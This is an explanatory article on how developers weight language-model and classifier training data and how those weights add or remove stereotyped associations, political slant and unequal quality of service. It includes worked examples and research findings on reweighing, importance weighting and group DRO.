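# How the weighting of training data adds bias to language models or removes it

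## What it means to weight training data, and how a weight reaches an output

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the passage and computing again. To train the model, developers run it on a very large collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that text reasonably well.

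A language model's training data mixes web pages, encyclopaedia articles, books, forum threads, news and computer code. Developers weight this data by making some sources appear more often than their size would warrant, limiting others, and discarding a lot of material. They usually do this to improve performance, since a model trained on more code tends to write better code. But sources also differ in who wrote them, whom they describe and what their authors believed. Weighting can therefore add or remove bias in how the model portrays people and politics, and in how well it works in each language or dialect.

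A data class is a group of training examples that share one weight. A developer may define classes by source, language, topic, quality tier, or the demographic group the texts are about.

### Training, one token at a time

Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the next token is "she" and the model gave it a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69 and at 10% it is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. After each batch of text, the training procedure uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters slightly in that direction before taking the next batch.

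The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the text, whether or not those frequencies describe the world accurately or fairly. Suppose a certain opening continues with "she" 86 times in 100 and with "he" the other 14. A model that puts 50% on "she" has an average loss of 0.69. One that puts 99% on "she" averages 0.65, because its loss is so high in the 14 cases where the next word is "he". The average is lowest, at about 0.41, when the model puts exactly 86% on "she".

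Pretraining, the first and longest stage, produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Some developers add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token prediction on a more selective mixture of data. Post-training comes last. In OLMo 3, a model family whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million example requests and answers. It then uses preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled with the one a rater preferred, and ends with tasks whose answers a program can check. Other developers first train a reward model on the preference data and use its scores. Each stage has its own data and so its own data weights.

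The early part of pretraining seems to matter most for stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 model checkpoints saved during training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score for preferring stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, around the time the model was becoming competent at ordinary language tasks. The score then stayed roughly level for the rest of training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

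### Five ways to give a class more or less weight

The most direct way to weight training data is to set the sampling weight of each class of data, which is the probability that the next training example comes from that class. The sampling weights for one training stage are together called the mixture. If forum posts have a sampling weight of 0.1, about one training example in ten is a forum post, however many forum posts exist.

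Giving a small class of data a high sampling weight can cause the run to repeat it. For example, if a source of 5 billion tokens has a sampling weight of 0.1 in a run of 200 billion tokens, the run draws 20 billion tokens from it and so passes over it four times, which is four epochs. Data can also be repeated without anyone choosing it. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites findings that 3–14% of the tokens in web collections such as Common Crawl are in near-identical copies across several documents. Unless someone removes the duplicates, a press release reprinted by 500 sites has 500 times the weight of one that appeared once.

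With a loss weight, an example appears as often as before, but the training procedure multiplies its loss by some number before computing the gradient. A filter is a rule or classifier that discards text, which amounts to giving that text a weight of zero. A developer can also change the placement of a class of text by holding it back for the last part of training, when few later updates remain to overwrite what the model has learned from it.

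*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes sampling, loss weighting and filtering as versions of one operation. The training objective is a sum over examples, with each example's loss multiplied by a number λ. If every λ must be 0 or 1, this is filtering. If all examples in a class of size n share the value w/n, it is a mixture in which the class has sampling weight w. If λ can be any non-negative number, it is general loss weighting. In practice, filtering out text saves computation, whereas a loss weight takes effect only after the model has processed the example. The formula does not cover placement, meaning when in training an example appears, because a sum has no order.

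Sampling a class twice as often has the same effect on the average training step as doubling its loss weight, apart from the step's length. If classes A and B have sampling weights 0.2 and 0.8 and average gradients g_A and g_B, the average step is 0.2 g_A + 0.8 g_B. Doubling A's loss weight changes it to 0.4 g_A + 0.8 g_B. Doubling how often A appears relative to B instead changes the sampling weights to 1/3 and 2/3, which makes the average step g_A/3 + 2g_B/3. This is the loss-weighted step divided by 1.2, so the direction is the same, and multiplying the step size by 1.2 makes the lengths equal.

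Averages don't show the noise, though. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) uses a toy problem with one parameter and two groups of data. The first group makes up 60% of the population and pulls the parameter toward 1. The second pulls it toward −1, and each group pulls only when the parameter is on that group's side of zero. The best overall value is 1. However, the first group makes up only 10% of the training sample, so loss weighting has to multiply its loss by 6.

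With reweighting at the first demonstration's step size of 0.5, each draw from the underrepresented group moves the parameter three times the distance to its target, so it lands twice as far away on the other side. From a start at 1.1, the parameter goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the region of the wrong answer, where the other group's small weight keeps it. With resampling, each draw halves the distance and the parameter settles at 1. Real training runs average over large batches, which dampens such jumps, so the danger is smaller than in this toy example. Still, a very large loss weight on a very rare class is riskier than the matching sampling weight, even though both are meant to produce the same result.

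### What a perfectly fitted model would predict

The effect of a weight on one particular prediction follows from the loss. Call the text so far the context, x, and a possible next token y. Let w_c be the weight of class c, counting both its sampling weight and its loss weight. Let p_c(x) be how often context x occurs in that class, and p_c(y|x) how often y follows x there. Added up over all classes, the weight of the examples in which y follows x is

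m(y) = Σ_c w_c p_c(x) p_c(y|x)

where Σ_c means "sum over the classes". If q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y, its loss on this context is the sum of −m(y) log q(y|x) over all tokens. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. At the lowest possible loss no such trade helps any more, and that requires the ratio m(y)/q(y|x) to be the same for every token. So q is simply m, rescaled to add up to 1:

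q(y|x) = [Σ_c w_c p_c(x) p_c(y|x)] / [Σ_c w_c p_c(x)]

This is a weighted average of the predictions a model would make if trained on each class alone. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for pretraining mixtures, assuming the model can represent any distribution. The factor p_c(x) is easy to overlook. Because of it, a class affects the prediction for a prompt in proportion to both its weight and how often it contains contexts of that kind. For example, a cookery site with a tiny sampling weight can still dominate predictions about sourdough.

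That factor has also been studied outside language models. In *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) showed that averaging predictors trained on different sources in fixed proportions can fail even on very simple problems, and that the proportions have to vary with how likely each source is to produce the input. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) apply the idea to language models in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They describe the usual weighting of datasets as heuristic, and propose training separate expert models and combining them with a gate. They prove that in theory such a combination can beat one model trained on the pooled data.

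### The nurse example

In a hypothetical example, two classes of text contain the opening "The nurse said that…". In class A, 70% of such openings continue with "she" and the rest with "he". In class B, the figure is 90%. The opening is four times as common in B as in A.

With equal weights, A contributes 1 part and B contributes 4, so the probability of "she" is (1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.9) / 5, or 86%. This is above the midpoint of 80% because B contains more text about nurses. Changing the weights to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B gives each class an equal share in this prediction and lowers the probability to 80%.

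| Weight on class A | Class A's share in this prediction | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

The first reductions require deep cuts to class B. A developer who wants 73.5% must cut it to a twentieth of the mixture, which also cuts everything else that class B was good for. No weighting of A and B gets below 70%, because an average cannot fall below its lowest member. If every available source leans the same way, changing their proportions can weaken the lean but cannot remove it.

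The same text can also be divided into a class where the opening continues with "she" and a class where it continues with "he". With equal weights on A and B, the ratio of "she" to "he" is 86 to 14. Weighting the "he" texts by 86/14, about 6.1, makes the split exactly 50%, and other weights can produce any other split. Weights can do this because the classes now separate the texts by pronoun, which is what the developer wants to change. The definition of the classes therefore limits what weights can do.

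Classes of this second kind come at a price. Source labels are free, since a developer knows which website a page came from, whereas someone has to decide which associations matter and detect them in billions of documents. A weight also applies to the whole text. The story with the male nurse may have a female secretary in the next paragraph, and that sentence gets the factor of 6.1 too. (A counterfactual edit, which changes the words themselves, gets around this particular problem.)

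If a context occurs in only one class, that class's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. A perfectly fitted model would therefore predict Swahili sentences equally well at a sampling weight of 0.001 or 0.5. Nobody expects this of a real model, because real models have limited parameters and limited text to learn from. So weights can shift stereotypes and slants even in an ideal model, but they affect the quality of service largely because real models aren't perfectly fitted.

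Results from Belenki and colleagues give a sense of how large this second effect is. They compared one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from the same seven sources in different mixtures. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. Depending on the mixture, perplexity ranged from 8.1 to 13.0 on Wikipedia text, but only from 15.7 to 17.6 on C4, a large collection of web pages.

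### How closely real models follow the formula

Most prompts never occurred word for word in the training text. A model handles them by drawing on similar contexts, so in practice p_c(x) loosely represents how much of class c resembles the prompt. Nobody can measure that share directly from a dataset. Loss weights can also lose their effect on what a large network learns once it fits every training example individually.

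Even a crude version of the formula is useful for prediction, however. Belenki and colleagues trained one small model per source and averaged the models' predictions using only the mixture weights, leaving out p_c(x). (For the nurse prompt, this shortcut would give 80% at equal weights, where the full formula gives 86%.) When they used these averages to help forecast how well models trained on actual mixtures would do, the rank correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.65 to 0.95 for a simple linear forecaster. This supports the formula for overall loss, but it is weaker evidence for any single prompt about nurses, because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an average over millions of tokens.

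Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared training data with model output more directly, for gender and occupation, in *How Far Can Bias Go?* They took 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each from Dolma, the published training corpus of the first OLMo model. They counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation, then had the model continue neutral openings about the same occupations and counted again. The base model's gender proportions followed the corpus closely but tilted slightly further away from women. An exact weighted average would not show this tilt. However, the corpus count covered only sentences that mentioned the occupation, while the model count covered whole generated passages, so the tilt could come partly from that difference rather than from the model amplifying the bias.

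Yahia and colleagues found the same link with a different method. They measured, for each pair of sentences in two stereotype tests, how much more often the stereotyped words occur together in the training corpus than the alternative words do. At the start of training, this measure had no relation to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in two model families, and it held for most types of bias.

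The formula fits post-training less well, partly because it only describes a model learning to imitate text, while the later stages of post-training reward preferred or correct answers. But even the imitation stage, supervised fine-tuning, can have unexpected effects. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the worker was a woman by 2.31, and by the end of post-training the odds were 3.14 times what they were before it. An occupation that started at an even split would go to about 70% women after fine-tuning and 76% by the end.

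The fine-tuning data do not obviously contain such a push. Female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the occupations lean male. Part of the first jump may be an artefact, because a base model needs a differently worded prompt from a model that follows instructions. The counts may also cover the wrong contexts. The formula depends on the text that resembles the prompt, so a few thousand short stories with heroines could outweigh a much larger number of coding exercises. Gadhia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

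The last step between a weight and an output is the choice of a token. If the program always takes the most probable one, an 86% chance of "she" for the nurse becomes 100%. Developers usually let the program choose at random, with a temperature setting that raises the probability of the leading option when set below 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the nurse's 86% becomes 93%. Gadhia and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character in OLMo 3, whereas the base model that Thaler and colleagues tested barely responded to such settings. The bias measured in generated text therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

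### Stereotypes, slant and unequal service

"Bias" can refer to many different problems. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) use it to mean unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. They stress that the term is normative, so anyone who uses it should explain who is harmed and how. Three kinds of bias matter most when weighting data.

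Stereotyped association is a tendency to attach traits, jobs or conduct to people because of their group, as when a model links Muslims with terrorism. Unequal quality of service means that a model works better for some groups or varieties of language than for others. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of software that fails to recognise a phrase in African-American English as English. Political slant is a consistent lean toward one side in a model's answers on contested public questions. The taxonomy of Gallegos and colleagues covers harms to social groups and does not include political slant, but the slant arises from the same training text.

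Researchers disagree about how to classify unequal performance. Gallegos and colleagues count it as a representational harm, meaning a harm in how a group is portrayed or regarded. Deas, in *Bias, Fairness, and Privacy*, lecture notes for a Columbia University course, counts it as an allocational harm, meaning that a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. The classification matters little for weighting, as long as researchers make clear what they measured.

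### How the common tests work

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, and one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype. In a typical pair, one sentence is a complaint about "gross old people" at the beach, and the other replaces "old" with "young". The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50% means no preference.

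StereoSet works much the same way, but its pairs keep the group fixed and change the description. Yahia and colleagues give the example of Italy being full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. StereoSet also includes a third, meaningless option to check whether the model has any command of language. This check is useful because an untrained model, which has no preferences, also scores near 50%.

Both tests count how often a model prefers one sentence to another, but ignore how strong the preference is. If a pair depended on the nurse prompt, a change of mixture that took "she" from 86% to 80% would not change the score, but a change from 51% to 49% would reverse the result for that pair. Scores also vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of one small model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial values and the order of the data. The overall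 CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.9 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.4 points. Researchers who do only one run per mixture could easily mistake that variation for an effect of reweighting. Some of the test items are also poor. Deas quotes a StereoSet sentence about liking Norwegian salmon (with "Norwegian" misspelt), which names a nationality but expresses no harmful stereotype.

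WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic thanked the receptionist because she had found the keys", "she" refers to the receptionist, which fits the stereotype that receptionists are women. If "he" replaces "she", the pronoun still refers to the receptionist, but the stereotype favors the mechanic. The benchmark measures bias as the drop in accuracy from the first kind of sentence to the second. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) notes that each item names two occupations and only one of them relates directly to the pronoun, which makes it harder to tell what drove the model's choice.

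BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of questions about short scenes. For example, a man of 75 and a man of 25 are in a phone shop, and the question is which of them could not work the phone. The ambiguous version of a scene doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that settles it. The score is the share of answers naming a person that follow the stereotype, rescaled so that zero means no lean. For ambiguous scenes, the score is multiplied by the error rate, so a model that correctly answers "unknown" scores close to zero. BBQ is nearer to real use than sentence pairs, but it needs a model that can answer questions. Yahia and colleagues found that copies of a model saved early in training often could not, even after five worked examples.

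One common way to measure political slant is to ask a model opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with those of the public. Deas warns that the results are highly sensitive to incidental features such as the format of the question. Another method uses paired prompts instead of poll questions. The tester sends two requests that differ only in the side to be argued, such as essays for stricter and looser gun laws, and compares how often the model refuses, how much it hedges and how well it argues. The evidence for two opposed positions is seldom equally strong, so a difference in the answers may reflect the evidence rather than the model's slant.

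Unequal quality is the simplest form of bias to test. The tester gives the model the same task in matching texts from different groups or languages and compares the accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the group that the model serves least well, shows poor results that an average can hide.

### Balance is a choice of target

A developer who uses weights to correct a bias must decide what the right figure is. Deas compares this to dividing a million dollars among five cities. An equal split, a split by population and a split by need are all defensible, but they give the cities different amounts. A developer training a model on two languages faces the same choice.

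The nurse prompt has at least three possible targets for the share of "she". Matching the corpus would leave it at 86%. Parity would lower it to 50%, which requires a weight of about 6.1 on the "he" texts. Matching the workforce would require a weight of about 0.68 on those texts if nine nurses in ten were women. Two developers trying to remove the bias could therefore push the same model in opposite directions, one by greatly raising the weight on the "he" texts and the other by lowering it.

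Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of their 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma, and that women were underrepresented in the corpus relative to United States labour statistics. Weighting toward workforce shares would therefore raise the share of women in most occupations, though weighting toward parity would raise it much further for carpenters. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3, by contrast, already overrepresented women relative to the workforce in nearly all occupations except the most heavily male ones, so a developer aiming for workforce shares would have to lower the share of women in most occupations. Gadhia and colleagues explicitly treat the labour statistics as a reference point, not as a target for models to match.

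## Reweighting classifiers, and why large networks can ignore the weights (2009–2021)

Researchers learned to use training weights to remove bias from classifiers years before large language models existed. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants into "hire" and "reject". It gives one answer per case, so its bias is easy to count. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) sought an accurate classifier whose predictions do not depend on a chosen attribute, such as sex, even though the outcomes in the training records do. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) compared several solutions, including a weighting scheme from the 2009 work that they call reweighing.

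### Reweighing a hiring record

Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied for a job, and the employer hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between the two hiring rates, here 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. A classifier that fits these records well will also tend to prefer men.

Reweighing keeps every record and its outcome, but gives each record a weight that depends on the applicant's group s and the outcome y:

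W(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

P(s) is the share of applicants in the group, P(y) is the share with that outcome, and P(s, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is the share that would have both if hiring had nothing to do with sex, and the bottom is the share that actually does. Women are half the applicants and the employer hired 40% of all applicants, so the top of the fraction for hired women is 20%. They are actually 10% of the records, so each one gets a weight of 2.

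| Applicants | Actual number | Number if hiring were unrelated to sex | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

With these weights, each sex counts as 20 hired and 30 rejected applicants, so both hiring rates are 40%, the same as the overall rate before weighting. As with the nurse texts sorted by pronoun, the weights can make the rates exactly equal because hired and rejected applicants are in separate classes. For training programs that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records until each of the four classes has its target size.

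The developer needs to know the group and outcome for every training record. The finished classifier doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input, and Kamiran and Calders prefer to leave it out, because it makes little sense to use sex in a decision when the aim is to show that the decision doesn't depend on it.

Reweighting does not change the other columns of the record, however, and those can reveal the group. Kamiran and Calders showed this by deleting the sensitive attribute and training decision trees on the remaining data. On Dutch census data, the gap between men and women in the predictions fell from 34.9 to 17.9 points, but on American census data it rose slightly, from 16.5 to 16.7 points. The American dataset has a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife", so removing the sex column hid very little.

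Reweighing is better than deletion because it uses the group labels to break the overall link between sex and outcome, but a column related to both can bring the link back. In the hiring records, for example, a classifier might see only whether an applicant has long experience, which is true of 24 of the 30 hired men, 12 of the 20 rejected men, 5 of the 10 hired women and 4 of the 40 rejected women. Without weights, 64% of the experienced applicants were hired. With the weights from the table, the figure is 55%. Both figures are above half, so a classifier that predicts the likelier outcome recommends everyone with long experience and nobody else, with or without the weights. It recommends 72% of the men and 18% of the women, a wider gap than in the employer's own decisions.

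Results were better on real data than in this deliberately awkward case. On the American census data, a decision tree's gap fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points with a variant of resampling that starts with borderline cases when it duplicates or drops examples. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing did reasonably well but left a larger gap.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when accuracy means agreement with the old records. Kamiran and Calders prove that each point of discrimination removed lowers accuracy by half a point if the classifier initially reproduces the records perfectly, the groups are the same size, and the total number of hires is fixed. To close the 40-point gap, the classifier has to move ten women from "reject" to "hire" and ten men the other way, so 20 of its 100 answers no longer match the record. If the employer was prejudiced, the record is a poor standard,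 and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is then debatable. They also note that some gaps have an acceptable explanation. If male drivers have had more accidents, an insurer that goes by past accidents will turn down more men, and the formula would remove that difference along with any caused by prejudice.

### A model more lopsided than its data

Reweighing is based on the idea that a classifier trained on balanced data will make balanced predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, showed that predictions can be more skewed than the training data. They trained a model to identify what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but only 16% of the cooks in the model's predictions for new photographs.

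Across 212 activities, the bias toward the more common sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points from the training data to the predictions. It grew by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up at least 70% of the training examples. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training data and 12% in the predictions. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. In a second experiment, on which objects appear alongside men and women, the average increase was 3.6 points.

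A likely reason is that the model has to choose one answer. If a photograph shows only hands and a frying pan, the safest guess for cooking is "woman", because it is right two times in three. Suppose the model recognized the cook's sex in half the photographs and guessed "woman" in the other half. Men would then make up half of 33%, or 16.5%, of the predicted cooks, very close to what Zhao and colleagues observed. They did not break down the errors this way, so the match may be a coincidence. Always choosing the most probable pronoun for the nurse has the same effect.

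Zhao and colleagues corrected the model's predictions rather than its training data. Their procedure adjusts the model's scores over a whole batch of photographs until the predicted share of men for each activity is within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data, or until it reaches a set number of attempts. This reduced the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the predicted share of men rose from 16% to 20%. Complete success would only have restored the training data's share of 33%, so a developer who considers that share biased still has to change the data or choose another target.

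### Loss weights that fade during training

By the late 2010s, developers routinely used loss weights to train neural networks, expecting the weights to work as they had on simpler models. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and reduced the loss weight of one class to create 17 settings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained for 1,000 epochs and repeated each setting with nine random seeds.

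Early in training, networks with a high weight on dogs labelled more of the test photographs as dogs, as expected. The difference then shrank, and by the end of training Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the weights and the share of photographs labelled as dogs.

The networks also agreed on individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 weight settings gave a test photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random seeds. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine seeds, which smooth out chance differences. Majority voting could mask a small effect of weighting, but that effect would be tiny relative to the weights' 65,000-fold range.

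Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as matching took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training photographs the wrong label, to test whether the weights had made no difference only because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. No sensible rule fits such data perfectly, but the weights still made no meaningful difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels one by one.

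Discarding photographs from one class had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The trained network labelled more images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate for the missing photographs did not correct this.

### Why the final boundary doesn't depend on the weights

The explanation starts from what happens after a network has classified all its training examples correctly. The usual loss for two categories is the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss with only two possible answers. If an example is on the correct side of the boundary between the categories, at distance m, its loss is

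ln(1 + e^(−sm))

where s is the steepness, meaning how quickly the model's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. Larger parameters make the model steeper. Once every example is on the correct side, a larger s lowers every loss, and no loss ever reaches zero. So training keeps making the parameters larger, long after the model has stopped making mistakes.

When sm is large, the loss is almost exactly e^(−sm). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

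w e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − ln(w)/s))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. Since w stays fixed while s grows, this distance shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the training data is one cat at position −1 and one dog at +1, and the cat's loss is multiplied by 256. The best boundary is where a small shift would lower one weighted loss as much as it raises the other. This is at ln(256)/(2s), where s is the steepness. With a steepness of 10, the boundary is at 0.28, which leaves more room on the cat's side. With a steepness of 100, it is at 0.028. As the steepness grows, the boundary approaches 0, halfway between the animals, where it would be without weights.

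With many examples, the ones nearest the boundary come to dominate training. At a steepness of 10, an example at distance 1 has a loss about 22,000 times that of an example at distance 2, so the farther example's loss is much smaller even with a weight of 256. Training ends up pushing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. This maximum-margin boundary depends only on where those examples are. Byrd and Lipton took the idea from a 2017 proof by Daniel Soudry and colleagues for linear models, whose boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

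This also explains why removing photographs worked. Deleting examples can remove the ones nearest the boundary, which moves the boundary. Repeating an example doesn't change its position, so the effect of a high sampling weight should fade just as that of a high loss weight does. A weight of zero is the exception because it removes the example.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a linear model's training data can be perfectly separated, its boundary approaches the maximum-margin one for any weights that are neither zero nor infinite. The weights affect only the speed, and training goes faster when examples near the boundary have larger weights. Whatever the weights, the bound on the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it requires squaring the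 number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Weights can therefore matter a great deal in a training run of ordinary length, even if their effect would eventually disappear.

If a linear model cannot separate the data, however, some examples stay on the wrong side of the boundary. A steeper model would increase their losses, so the steepness stops growing in the directions that matter for them. Xu and colleagues prove that the weights then determine where the solution settles. They have a similar result about the margin for neural networks, but it requires a network without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer), and their experiments used a network with only five hidden units. For large networks, most of the evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

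### Partial remedies

If the effect of the weights fades because the parameters grow without limit, a developer can preserve it by limiting that growth. One way is early stopping, which ends training before the effect disappears. Another is an L2 penalty, a term added to the loss that increases with the squares of the parameters. In the example with one cat and one dog, a penalty that held the steepness at 10 would keep the boundary at 0.28 however long training continued.

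Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not, although developers often treat the two as interchangeable. The theory predicts this, because dropout doesn't penalize large parameters. Weights also still had some effect after 1,000 epochs in a network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but the effect vanished without it. This result was less expected, and Byrd and Lipton had no firm explanation for it.

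These remedies make it hard to predict the effect of a given weight. If a developer triples a group's weight, the result also depends on the strength of the penalty or the number of epochs, which people normally choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that produces the correct amount of weighting. Xu and colleagues add that a penalty strong enough to preserve the effect of the weights also changes the margin, and so may not improve results on new data.

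### Training for the worst-served group

The weights so far were fixed before training. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes them as it goes. Its aim is the lowest possible loss for whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the lowest average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a stable version for neural networks, which works as follows:

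1. Divide the training data into groups and give each group g a weight q_g, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Take a batch of examples and compute the average loss for each group, loss_g.
3. Update each weight: q_g ← q_g exp(η × loss_g), where η sets how fast the weights can change.
4. Divide every weight by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters, multiplying each group's gradient by its weight, and return to step 2.

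Suppose there are two groups with equal weights, η is 0.1, and the losses are 0.2 and 1.2. After one update the weights are 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. In practice the growing weight brings down the second group's loss, and the weights stop moving apart when the losses are equal. For simple problems in which the loss has a single valley, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. (DoReMi, a method for choosing pretraining mixtures, later adopted group DRO.)

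Sagawa and colleagues show that a developer could find the right weights in advance and keep them fixed for the single-valley problems, but not in general. In their counterexample, a compromise between two examples has a worst loss of 0.6. With any fixed weights, however, minimizing the weighted loss leads to one of two extremes, each of which fits one example well and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

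They tested group DRO on three tasks with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell water birds from land birds, but most water birds appear in front of water. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, with the L2 penalty and the number of epochs tuned. "Balanced sampling" means sampling every group equally often.

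| Task | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 water birds on land | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training, while raising accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points.

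But group DRO depended on the remedies described above. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, group DRO scored 41.1% for blond men, the same as ordinary training. It also did no better than ordinary training on MultiNLI, although it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The lack of improvement follows from the update rule, because once the loss is close to zero for every group, exp(η × loss) is close to 1 for all of them and the weights stop changing. With early stopping, the score for the worst CelebA group rose to 88.3%.

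Early stopping without group DRO made worst-group accuracy worse. On Waterbirds, it was 6.7% for ordinary training with early stopping. When a model can't fit every example, training on average loss lowers accuracy on the 56 birds in the rare group.

Models also memorize small groups more easily, and so learn less from them that applies to new cases. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but with C at 4 it overcompensated and the model did worse on the larger groups.

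### Simple balancing does about as well

Group DRO is slower and more complicated than fixed weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with two much simpler methods. One draws from every group equally often, and the other discards random examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The comparison used the same three tasks and added CivilComments, in which a model has to recognize toxic comments from online forums. In that dataset, 16% of comments that mention a demographic group such as Muslims or women are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

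Averaged over the four tasks, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for balanced sampling, 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO leads only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and balanced sampling and discarding scored just under 70%. Without MultiNLI, balanced sampling and group DRO both average 81.3%, and discarding averages 82.2%. On CivilComments, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 72.0%, while group DRO reached 69.9%.

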